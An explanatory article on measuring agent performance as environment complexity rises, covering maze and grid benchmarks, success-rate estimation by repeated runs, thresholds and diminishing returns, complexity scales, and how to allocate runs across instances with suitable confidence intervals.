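# Simulating agents at rising levels of environment complexity: how to estimate performance curves, thresholds and diminishing returns

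## What a graded simulation experiment measures

A graded simulation experiment measures how complex an environment an agent can handle. An experimenter puts the agent (a trained neural network, a language model with tools, or a short hand-written program) into a simulated environment and lets it attempt a task many times. Then the experimenter makes the environment harder by a controlled amount and repeats the trials. Plotting the agent's success rate against the environment's complexity gives a performance curve. People use these curves to judge which work an agent can take on, or whether more training would be worth the cost.

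The terms agent and environment come from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and reward. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines both as probability rules. The agent takes the history so far and assigns probabilities to its next action. The environment takes that history, including the action, and assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward. Because both can behave randomly, a single run is weak evidence of how well an agent performs. To measure an agent's intelligence with a single number, Legg and Hutter proposed averaging its performance over a huge class of environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight. This average doesn't show how performance changes with complexity, so a graded experiment plots performance with complexity on the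 horizontal axis.

### A small experiment with mazes

*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) places an agent in a small grid of cells whose inner walls it cannot see. The agent has to find a key, open a treasure chest and leave by the only exit. Each turn it tries to move up, down, left or right and gets back a line of text, for instance that a wall is in the way. It knows the size of the grid and its starting cell, and must work out the rest from the results of its moves. Some mazes also have rivers that carry the agent downstream, or pits that drop it into another pit. The agent has a limited number of moves, such as 70 for a 3×3 maze.

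An instance is one particular maze, and a run is one complete attempt at it. A run here ends when the model succeeds or exhausts its budget. A complexity level is a set of mazes with the same size and rules. Potapov ran four light language models on ten mazes per level, ten times per maze, so each model's success rate at a level is based on 100 runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the four on small mazes, succeeded in 79% of runs on one level of plain 3×3 mazes, 39% on plain 4×4 mazes and 1% on 5×4 mazes with both rivers and pits. These three points form a performance curve, but a rough one, because the last level changes both the size and the rules.

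Potapov also ran an agent that picks its direction at random. It escaped the same three levels in 24%, 9% and 3% of runs. None of the four models beat it on the 5×4 mazes, which readers could not tell from the models' figures alone.

The random walker also helps separate complexity, which is the setting the designer chooses, from difficulty, which is how hard an instance turns out to be for the agents that attempt it. Adding rivers to the 3×3 mazes barely changed the random walker's score (24% against 22%), but the same change lowered the score of another model, MiniMax M2.7, from 28% to 8%. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, estimates difficulty together with the agents' abilities from their successes and failures.

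Many experiments generate their instances with a program. The program takes a level's settings and a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so anyone can recreate the same instance. An agent's random choices can have a seed too. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) presents a benchmark of 37 grid-world tasks at four levels from easy to expert. The level sets properties such as grid size and the number of objects, and the seed determines the layout. Every agent faces the same 25 evaluation seeds for each task and level, and training uses a separate pool of 2,000 seeds. If a task gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the curve can show the mean score. *Agentick* rescales such scores so that 0 is the random agent's result and 1 is the result of a strong reference program written for the task.

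### Estimating a success rate by repetition

In 1946, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was playing solitaire while recovering from an illness. According to Eckhardt (1987), he spent a long time trying to work out the chance of winning a Canfield layout with combinatorics, then wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out a hundred games and count the successes. John von Neumann adopted the idea to calculate how neutrons multiply in a fission device, with each simulated neutron history corresponding to one game. The technique became known as the Monte Carlo method, after the casino.

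For an agent in a maze the recipe is the same. Score each run 1 for success and 0 for failure, and take the average over *n* runs. Carnegie Mellon University's *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation* (2024), a course handout, goes through the proof that this average approaches the true success rate *p*. A single run has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent runs divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of the result:

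standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Gemini's 79% in 100 runs thus has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it to 2 points would take four times as many runs, or 400. The same model scored 71% on a second level of plain 3×3 mazes. The 8-point difference is about 1.3 times its own standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

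The product *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than a quarter, so with 2,500 runs the standard error is at most one percentage point, whatever the success rate. With 25 runs it can be as large as 10 points, which matters when reading the result for any single task and level in Agentick. At the bottom of a curve, the size of the error relative to the success rate matters more than its size in points. Getting the standard error down to a tenth of the success rate takes 25 runs when the rate is 80%, but 9,900 when it is 1%.

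This assumes that the runs are independent draws from one distribution and that a program can check each outcome. Ten runs through the same maze share its walls, so they are not fully independent, and the formula tends to understate the error of an estimate for mazes in general.

Monte Carlo tree search, reviewed by Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues in *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), has a confusingly similar name but works inside the agent, which samples possible futures before it acts. *V-VLAPS* (2026), a paper on planning for robots, describes the usual cycle. The search follows a promising branch of possible moves, adds a new position to it, simulates onward from there and passes the result back up the branch. After many cycles, the agent makes one real move. Language models can use the same search while answering, without changing their parameters. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*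 (2026) gives 20 to 50 simulated futures as a usual setting for autonomous agents.

The futures an agent simulates while planning need to be counted separately from the runs the experimenter simulates. Suppose a maze agent simulates 50 futures before each of the 20 moves in a run, and an experimenter runs it 100 times. The agent simulates 100,000 futures in total, but the experiment produces only 100 results, so the sample size *n* is 100.

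### An agent simple enough to calculate

An imaginary agent, the example agent, makes it possible to see what a performance curve looks like when nothing unusual is going on. Its task has *L* steps. It gets each step right with probability *q*, its step reliability, independently of all the others, and one mistake fails the run. It therefore succeeds with probability *q* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *q*^*L*. With *q* = 0.97 the results are these:

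| Steps *L* | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.008 |

An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time fails almost half of its twenty-step tasks. Doubling the task length squares the success rate. Success falls to 50% at ln 0.5 / ln 0.97, or about 23 steps.

Some real curves look much like this one. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) gave language models a written list of facts about a 40×40 maze with two keys and asked for the whole route. It graded the mazes by *L*, the number of actions in the correct solution, and ran 40 problems at each length, five times each. Success fell roughly as exp(−*L*/*L*₀), which is the example agent's formula with *L*₀ = −1/ln *q*. The fitted *L*₀ ranged from 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.6 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. These values correspond to step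 reliabilities of about 0.988 and 0.54, and to 50% success at roughly 59 actions and 1 action.

Ord concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate of AI agents probably drops as a task proceeds. This replaces the suggestion in Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, that agents have a fixed chance of failing at each step. The earlier paper covered software and research tasks and measured their length by the time a human needs.

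*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the curve alone cannot support that conclusion either, because tasks differ from one another. If step reliability is 0.99 in half the instances at a level and 0.95 in the other half, average success is 0.59 at 20 steps and 0.40 at 40. A single constant failure rate across all instances would give 0.35 at 40 steps, the square of 0.59. The curve therefore flattens as if the agent became more reliable with each step, even though the failure rate within each instance is constant.

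Zhao also found direct evidence against a fixed *q*. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seem to have caused much of the drop. The example agent is therefore best used as a baseline to compare with real data, and even a good match doesn't establish what happens within a run.

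### Two horizontal axes

An experiment can also hold the environment fixed and vary the agent's resources, meaning anything added to improve it, such as a larger model, more training, more thinking time, extra attempts or further agents. Berseth trained agents from screen images with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Average success on the tasks with recovered training curves was 0.243 after 500,000 training steps, 0.329 after a million, 0.377 after 1.5 million and 0.393 after two million. This is also a performance curve, but it rises, and people use it to ask how much more of a resource each improvement takes.

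Some quantities could go on either axis, as a condition of the environment or as a resource for the agent. Potapov treats the step budget as one of the maze's conditions, and halving it cut Gemini's score from 79% to 43% on the 3×3 level. An experimenter who wanted to know whether extra steps improve performance would treat the same budget as a resource. Either choice works as long as the experimenter states it and holds the other quantities constant.

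The two axes also interact. In the example agent, complexity sets *L* and a useful resource raises *q*. Suppose extra training halves the error per step, from 3% to 1.5%. The 50% point doubles, from 23 steps to 46, but success rises by 7 percentage points on five-step tasks and by 25 points on forty-step tasks. In Potapov's mazes, the gain from a resource was also uneven across real models. Letting an agent write notes to itself before each move raised GPT-5.5's success rate on the 5×4 mazes from 30% to 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 40% to 70%, based on only a few runs. The lighter models solved none, even with notes.

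### Thresholds and diminishing returns

"Threshold" is a loose word for several features of a curve, and different decisions hang on them.

A crossing point is the complexity at which a performance curve falls to a chosen success rate. When complexity is measured by task length, in steps or in human working time, the crossing point is usually called a horizon, so the example agent has a 50% horizon of 23 steps. Crossing points help people decide which tasks to hand over to an agent, but the success rate they need is rarely 50%. Ord mentions uses that call for 80%, 99% or even 99.9999%. The example agent's 80% horizon is about 7 steps. Its 99% horizon is a third of a step, so it falls short of 99% even on one-step tasks.

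A breakpoint is a place where the slope of the curve changes. The example agent's curve has none when success is plotted on a logarithmic scale, because the curve is then a straight line. A breakpoint in real data may mean that something new has started to go wrong, perhaps that the agent's memory has filled up, and developers can look for the cause at that level of complexity.

A cliff is a large drop in success between two adjacent complexity levels. Operators need a safety margin near a cliff, because a dependable agent can become useless when a task is slightly more complex than expected. Whether a cliff appears depends partly on the spacing of the levels. The example agent loses only 3% of its remaining success with each added step, but if 5 and 80 steps were adjacent test levels, its success rate would drop from 0.86 to 0.09 between them. Ramezanali and colleagues describe sharp performance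 cliffs in their mazes, but the exponential curve they fitted has no point at which a collapse begins. Their *L*₀ is the level at which the curve reaches a success rate of 37%.

Diminishing returns set in when each further unit of a resource adds less performance than the one before, on a stated scale. Measuring them helps decide when to stop adding the resource. In Berseth's training runs, the second half-million steps added 0.086 to the success rate and the fourth added 0.016, less than a fifth as much. The scale has to be stated because whether returns diminish can depend on the measure. If the example agent's step reliability rises evenly from 0.97 to 0.98 to 0.99, its success rate on twenty-step tasks rises from 0.54 to 0.67 to 0.82, so equal gains per step produce growing gains per task.

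## How environments are graded by complexity

A crossing point or a cliff is a position on the horizontal axis, so its meaning depends on how that axis measures complexity. Potapov graded mazes by their size and rules. Other experimenters use the length of the environment's description, the complexity of the behaviour that succeeds in it, the time a skilled person takes, or the results of earlier agents. Which of two environments ranks as harder can depend on the measure used.

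### Generator settings

The simplest way to grade complexity is by a setting of the program that generates the instances. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several common settings, including the number of interaction steps, tools, objects the environment tracks, and lines of code. These settings take almost no computation to measure and anyone can reproduce them, but changing one often changes several things at once.

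The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a clear example. The solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. Each added disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, and it triples the number of legal positions. The method stays the same, however many disks there are. The solver moves everything above the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest disk, and puts the rest back on top of it.

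The example agent, which gets each step right 97% of the time, would do this well:

| Disks | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 |
| Success rate | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Plotting the results against the number of moves gives the same exponential curve as before. If they are plotted against the number of disks instead, the agent seems to break down at around five, although neither the agent nor the rule has changed. The choice of axis matters in the dispute over language models' collapses on puzzles of this kind.

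Changing the number of agents also has several effects. *A Question of Balance* (Lloyd-Kelly, Gobet and Lane, 2015) used Tileworld, a 35×35 grid in which agents push tiles into holes for a reward. Going from two agents to eight raises the number of possible states from about 10^589 to 10^600, or from 10^12 to 10^14 from a single agent's viewpoint. It also increases competition for the same tiles, so either change could be responsible if scores fall. The state count alone is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi has about 3.5 billion positions and a child can learn the rule that solves it.

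### Separating the settings

One remedy is to vary the settings separately. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 580 scenarios, such as looking up orders or arranging meetings, and recorded how many tools each scenario offered and how many turns it needed. A turn is a batch of tool calls that can run side by side, and a new one begins when a call depends on an earlier result. Claude Opus 4.5's average score fell from 78.2 with one tool to 62.3 with seven, and from 82.3 with one turn to 51.2 with seven. The researchers concluded that long chains of dependent steps are the bigger obstacle. Seven of the eight work at Vectara, whose agent platform is one of the three they tested, though scores differed little between platforms.

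The paper calls the two axes orthogonal, but it sorts finished scenarios by each count instead of generating every combination of the two. Scenarios that need seven turns may well offer more tools than those that need one, in which case some of the drop the paper attributes to turns comes from tools.

*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) uses a task that always takes eight operations. It varies the task's depth (the longest chain of operations that must happen in order), the number of candidates to choose from in each operation, the number of changing values to keep track of, whether the environment repeats those values after each step, and which of two ways the dependencies are arranged. Anand, Wang and Du generated all 192 combinations of these settings, with 256 instances of each.

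Most of the agents were short programs with a known handicap, so the right diagnosis was clear in advance. A program that remembered only two values solved every task when the environment repeated the values, but only about 1% of tasks with eight values when it didn't. The success rate of a program that checked one candidate and then guessed fell from 100% with two candidates to zero with eight. Greater depth barely affected either program, but it sharply lowered the success rate of a third, which tried the operations in random order. Another program indexed the candidates in advance, and the number of candidates did not affect its performance.

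Even in this design, depth does not fully determine difficulty. At depth two, the eight operations can form four separate pairs, each with a fixed order. A random order gets each pair right half the time, so it succeeds with probability (1/2)^4, or 1 in 16. If four operations must instead all come before the other four, the depth and the amount of work are the same, but only 1 random order in 70 succeeds.

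### The length of the shortest program

A more general scale is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes the whole environment. Legg and Hutter's weights are based on it, as is the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, a test that samples environments as random programs. No algorithm can compute it exactly, so experimenters usually compress a description of the environment with a tool such as gzip and use the compressed size as an estimate.

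*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proves that the length of an environment's program limits how complex the best policy has to be. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Given the environment's program, one can write a policy that simulates every possible course of action and picks the best, and this policy is only slightly longer than the program.

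The ceiling is often useless in practice because it ignores computing time. The rules of chess are short, so a short program can play perfectly if it has practically unlimited time. There is also no matching floor, because an environment with an enormous description can still pose a trivial task. For example, it might produce an endless stream of patternless symbols and reward the agent for copying each one.

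The presence of other agents further weakens the link between an environment's complexity and how well an agent performs in it. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) tested learning algorithms in nine-cell worlds where one scripted character leaves rewards and another leaves penalties. On their own, three standard algorithms slowly approached an average reward of about 0.5, the level of a simple program that follows the rewarding character. When the three shared a world with each other and an agent that moved at random, none reached 0.02 in 10,000 steps.

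Part of that fall came from the agents splitting a limited supply of reward, but the paper attributes it mainly to the number of situations to learn. These algorithms keep a table with an entry for each situation, and each extra agent multiplies the number of entries. Without the random agent, two of the three got close to 0.2, but only after about 100,000 steps.

The authors then compared scores with the gzip size of each world's description, which left out the learners. More complex worlds still tended to give lower scores, but they judged the link weaker than for an agent alone. They plotted only the shared worlds and gave no correlations, so it is hard to say how much weaker. Adding the other agents to the description would not obviously help, because a program that moves at random takes about one line but can still make the world much harder to learn.

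### How complex a policy has to be

Hernández-Orallo proposes measuring the complexity of policies instead of the environment's description. He considers an environment easy if many simple policies do well in it. The length of the simplest policy that gets the best possible score has two weaknesses as a measure of difficulty. A much simpler policy may score almost as well, and the measure is unstable in samples. For one environment, it rose from 7 to 15 when he drew more policies.

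He therefore asks how many policies one would have to try. Suppose policies come up at random, with each extra bit of complexity halving a policy's chance of being drawn. Choose a tolerance γ, such as 25%, and set the target at

target = *R*_mean + (1 − γ)(*R*_max − *R*_mean)

where *R*_mean and *R*_max are the average and best rewards over all the policies. Let *N* be the number of draws that gives an even chance of at least one policy reaching the target. The difficulty is log₂ *N*, so a difficulty of 3 means about 8 draws and a difficulty of 10 about 1,000.

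Reversing the same calculation gives an environment response curve. The horizontal axis shows ability, measured as the logarithm of the number of draws, and the vertical axis shows the reward that this many draws have a 50% chance of reaching. The environment separates agents well over the range of ability where the curve is steep.

He tried this on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 such rules. An agent sits on one of 21 cells arranged in a ring, sees its own cell and the neighbouring ones, and can move or change the cell it is on. It earns more when there are more 1s nearby. The policies were 1,900 random programs of up to 20 instructions, each running for 300 steps, and he later repeated the experiment with 9,500. The difficulties of four rules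 came out as follows:

| Rule | Best reward, 1,900 policies | 25% tolerance, 1,900 policies | 25% tolerance, 9,500 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 4.88 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| 122 | 8.01 | 7.38 | 7.55 |
| 164 | 8.81 | 8.34 | 9.39 |
| 110 | 8.90 | 3.10 | 8.87 |

Matching the best reward takes about 30 draws under rule 184 and nearly 500 under rule 110. The length of the environments' descriptions would not have predicted this gap, because the rule is a number from 0 to 255 and accounts for at most 8 bits. The compressibility of the automata's patterns is also a poor guide to difficulty, since rule 164 produces the most compressible pattern of the four when no agent interferes but is among the hardest to do well in. The scores of agents that acted at random also revealed little, because they clustered tightly under each rule.

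These difficulty estimates can be fragile because they are relative to the best policy found so far. At 25% tolerance, Rule 110 is the easiest of the four in the smaller sample and the second hardest in the larger one. The larger sample contained a better policy, which raised the best known reward from 0.74 to 0.81 and the 25% target to about 0.75, out of reach of the best policy in the smaller sample.

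Related measures that rely on random policies have misranked robot-arm tasks by difficulty. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) introduced a measure of how strongly a policy's parameters determine its score, on the assumption that a stronger effect means an easier task. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) computed it from 10,000 untrained networks. When the reward grew steadily as the arm approached its target, the measure rated a two-link arm easier than a one-link arm, but trained agents took longer to learn the two-link arm, as roboticists would expect. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random networks rarely land near good policies, so the measure mostly reflects differences among bad ones.

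Policy complexity also measures only how hard it is to find the right behaviour. Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi barely raises its policy complexity, because the same short rule solves it, but an agent that sometimes makes mistakes will fail more often over the longer solution.

### Human working time

Many tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program, have no generator or compact description, but experimenters can still time skilled people doing them. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) calls human completion time a gold standard among the measures available after people or agents have attempted a task. Completion time puts very different tasks on one scale, in a unit that readers understand.

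Human completion times are slow and expensive to collect, which makes them impractical for thousands of generated mazes. They also depend on who is doing the task and how well that person knows the material. The larger problem is that different tasks are hard for people and for machines. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes a person many minutes and a computer almost no time. Researchers therefore need to test how well human time predicts agents' success on each kind of task.

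### Difficulty from agents' own results

The last scale starts from the failures themselves. In the simplest model of item response theory, the Rasch model, each agent has an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b*, and

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

An agent whose ability (θ) equals the task's difficulty (*b*) succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if two units above, 88%. Fitting the model means choosing the values of θ and *b* that make the observed results likely.

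*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for defensive computer security, applies the model to 250 tasks that every agent attempted four times. It places 66 of the tasks above the strongest agent's ability, so that agent is expected to fail each of them more than half the time. Refitting the model to resampled data gave between 48 and 78 such tasks, so where individual tasks fall on this scale is fairly uncertain.

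Krsteski and Meyer fitted the same model to results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They warn that the fitted difficulty reflects anything that affects success, so a task can look hard because it is impossible or its grader is too strict, and easy because the agents saw it in training. They also tried to predict difficulty from the task descriptions alone. Description length barely helped, with a rank correlation of 0.086, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Their best combination of features reached 0.399, but only 0.225 on benchmarks left out of the fitting.

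A performance curve can be circular. If an agent's own failures determine which tasks count as difficult, its success rate will fall as difficulty rises, whatever the agent is like. Difficulty should therefore be estimated from other agents' results. Even then, the model assumes a smooth S-shaped curve, so the fit could hide a sudden drop in performance.

### Checks for a graded set

Every instance should be solvable, whatever the scale. The usual proof is a reference program that solves it. Anand and colleagues used one that could track everything, and they set the experiment to stop if it ever failed. Naik and colleagues discarded scenarios without a workable solution, such as a request for the refund status of all returned orders when no tool could list those orders.

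An environment must give the agent enough information to find a winning sequence of actions, not just contain one. In one variant, Anand and colleagues changed the values at random after each operation without showing the new ones. With four candidates per operation, the best possible agent must guess correctly seven times in a row and finishes 1 run in 16,384 on average, so a low score there does not measure the agent's ability.

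The levels should also have the same order of difficulty for more than one agent, preferably agents that work in different ways. Potapov's rivers, for example, lowered MiniMax M2.7's performance far more than the random walker's. If the order differs between agents, the scale probably mixes several kinds of complexity, which a single curve will hide.

*OmniaBench* (2026) names eight sources of difficulty for agents, including ambiguous requirements and large amounts of structured data, and its tasks can combine several. This adds variety but makes a drop in success hard to explain. Changing one factor at a time, or running all the combinations, makes it easier to tell which factors caused the drop. Where two factors cannot be separated, as with disks and moves in the Tower of Hanoi, the experimenter can at least report both and plot the results against each.

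Each level also needs several instances. With only one maze per level, a sudden drop in performance may just mean that one maze was unusually hard for its level.

Finally, the levels should lie on both sides of the expected threshold. Anand and colleagues gave their tasks to a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which completed none of 256. No setting appeared to make a difference, because the score was already zero and could not fall. A short pilot can prevent this by finding some levels at which the agent nearly always succeeds and some at which it usually fails. For the example agent, three to seven disks would be a sensible range, because its 50% point lies between four and five. Starting at eight disks would produce a flat line near zero.

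## How many runs and how many instances each level needs

Each point on a performance curve is an average over several instances at one level, and often over repeated runs of each instance. Potapov's 100 runs per level came from ten mazes with ten runs each. Running 100 different mazes once each would have given a more precise estimate from the same number of runs, unless all the mazes at a level were equally hard.

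### Instances and repeated runs

Statisticians call this arrangement a nested design, because runs belong to instances and instances belong to levels. Luck enters a level's average in two ways. The generator may produce unusually easy instances, and the agent may do unusually well in its runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the combined effect. Let σ_b² be the between-instance variance, which measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from one instance to another. Let σ_w² be the within-instance variance, which measures how much the outcome varies when the agent repeats the same instance. With *N* instances and *T* runs of each,

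variance of the level's mean = ( σ_b² + σ_w² / *T* ) / *N*

and the standard error is the square root of this. Extra runs shrink only the within-instance part, because running the same maze again gives no information about other mazes. Extra instances shrink both parts.

The intraclass correlation is the between-instance share of the total variance:

intraclass correlation = σ_b² / ( σ_b² + σ_w² )

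The intraclass correlation is the variance in mean score between instances, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance between runs on the same instance. It is 0 when every instance at the level is equally hard for the agent, and 1 when the agent always succeeds at some instances and always fails at the rest. If each run ends in success or failure, the two variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the mean success rate.

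Suppose the mean is 0.5 and the intraclass correlation is 0.6. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.15 lies between instances and 0.10 within them. Ten instances with ten runs each give a variance of (0.15 + 0.10/10)/10 = 0.016 and a standard error of about 0.13. A hundred instances with one run each give 0.25/100 = 0.0025 and a standard error of 0.05. These are four ways to spend 100 runs:

| Instances | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
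|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of each | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Standard error | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Going from 10 to 100 runs on each of the same ten instances would take 900 more runs and lower the standard error only from 0.126 to 0.123.

The formula for independent runs gives 0.05 for every column of the table. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The nested formula gave a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave 0.025, which is almost three times too small. In Potapov's experiment, Gemini's 79% has a standard error of 4 points if all ten mazes were equally hard, but about 10 points if the intraclass correlation was 0.6.

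These errors apply to the whole level, including instances that nobody generated. If an experimenter only wants to know how the agent does on the instances in the test, the between-instance variance drops out. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. The agent failed 83 tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight. For a session's overall success rate of about 19.5%, the formula for independent runs gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points. That is too large for a repeat on the same tasks, where only the variation within tasks matters and the standard error is 1.0. It is too small for a fresh set of 128 similar tasks, for which the same data imply about 3.0. A performance curve normally describes levels rather than particular instances, so the larger error is usually the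 one to report.

### How much instances differ

The example agent has an intraclass correlation of zero because its chance of success depends only on the number of steps, so rerunning an old instance is as informative as running a new one. In the earlier mixture of instances with step reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, the success rates at 20 steps are 0.82 and 0.36, and the intraclass correlation is about 0.22.

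For real agents it is often higher. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran language models 64 times on every question in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tools. They tested two models with web search on its three levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, success rate | 23% | 23% | 7% |
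| GPT-4o, intraclass correlation | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5, success rate | 62% | 54% | 44% |
| GPT-5, intraclass correlation | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents, eight model setups had intraclass correlations between 0.50 and 0.74. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Astra was more consistent between runs, solving 42 of 50 computer tasks in all five runs and six in none. These results imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.93, so the four extra runs of each task added very little information.

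Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high intraclass correlation as a sign that an agent is consistent, and they advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the correlation also rises. This rule is doubtful because the correlation also depends on how much the instances differ. The example agent has a correlation of zero even though its behaviour never changes. The intraclass correlation is more useful for planning an experiment than for judging an agent.

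Estimates from a small number of runs can also be too high. For GPT-4o on level 3, Mustahsan and colleagues got 0.43 from two runs per question and 0.30 from 64. They attribute the decline to regression to the mean, but most of it comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the questions' average scores as the between-question variance. That variance also includes chance variation from the runs behind each average. Subtracting σ_w²/*T* removes this excess, so a pilot with a few runs per instance can give a usable estimate if it covers enough instances.

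### When to repeat an instance

For a fixed total number of runs, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using as many different instances as possible. The within-instance part of the variance is σ_w² divided by the total number of runs, however the runs are divided among instances, so only the between-instance part depends on the number of instances. If a maze generator can make new instances with almost no effort, the best number of runs per instance is one.

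Instances that people have to write and check are expensive. Minimising the variance for a given budget then gives

best *T* = √( (cost of an instance / cost of a run) × σ_w² / σ_b² )

If adding an instance uses as much of the budget as ten runs and the intraclass correlation is 0.6, the optimal number of runs per instance is about 2.6, so two or three would do.

Repeats are also necessary for finding out which instances are hard. With one run each, an experimenter cannot tell an instance the agent never solves from one it solves half the time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a standard formula for the reliability of an average over *n* runs, meaning the share of its variance that reflects real differences:

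reliability = *n* × ICC / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC)

where ICC is the intraclass correlation. The paper applies this to agent configurations attempting the same task, with 0.8 as the target. Applied to instances, the same target takes three runs of each at a correlation of 0.6 and ten at 0.3.

The number of repeats can vary by task. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of language models controlling robots, used four layouts for each of the 23 tasks with the most variable results and one for each of the other 19. The overall score from these 111 episodes varied less than the score from running every task three times, which took 126 episodes. Agents trained from scratch also need to be tested across several separately trained copies, because the copies can differ from one another.

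### Intervals for a success rate

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped curve. The interval is unreliable when the success rate is near 0 or 1. If an agent fails all ten of its runs, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. One success in ten gives an interval from −0.09 to 0.29, although a success rate can't be negative. Results like these are common at the ends of a performance curve.

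The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate success rate instead of from the estimate. It keeps every *p* that lies within 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the observed share *p̂*. Solving for the two ends gives

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is calculated directly from the probabilities of the possible counts. It excludes any success rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary.

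A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the experiment. If all rates are equally plausible at first, then after *s* successes and *f* failures their plausibility follows a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Successes | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.28 | 0 to 0.31 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
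| 1 of 10 | −0.09 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.45 | 0.02 to 0.41 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

With ten runs, then, a 50% result is compatible with an agent that usually fails and with one that usually succeeds.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared these methods on simulated evaluations with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the results, were also too narrow. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, even in small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

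All four columns assume independent runs, so they suit a level with one run per instance but not one with ten instances and ten runs each. If 50 of those 100 runs succeed, an interval of 0.40 to 0.60 is far too narrow. A simple remedy is to average the runs of each instance and treat the ten averages as the data. With an intraclass correlation of 0.6, this gives an interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.79, using the multiplier 2.26 instead of 1.96 because there are only ten averages.

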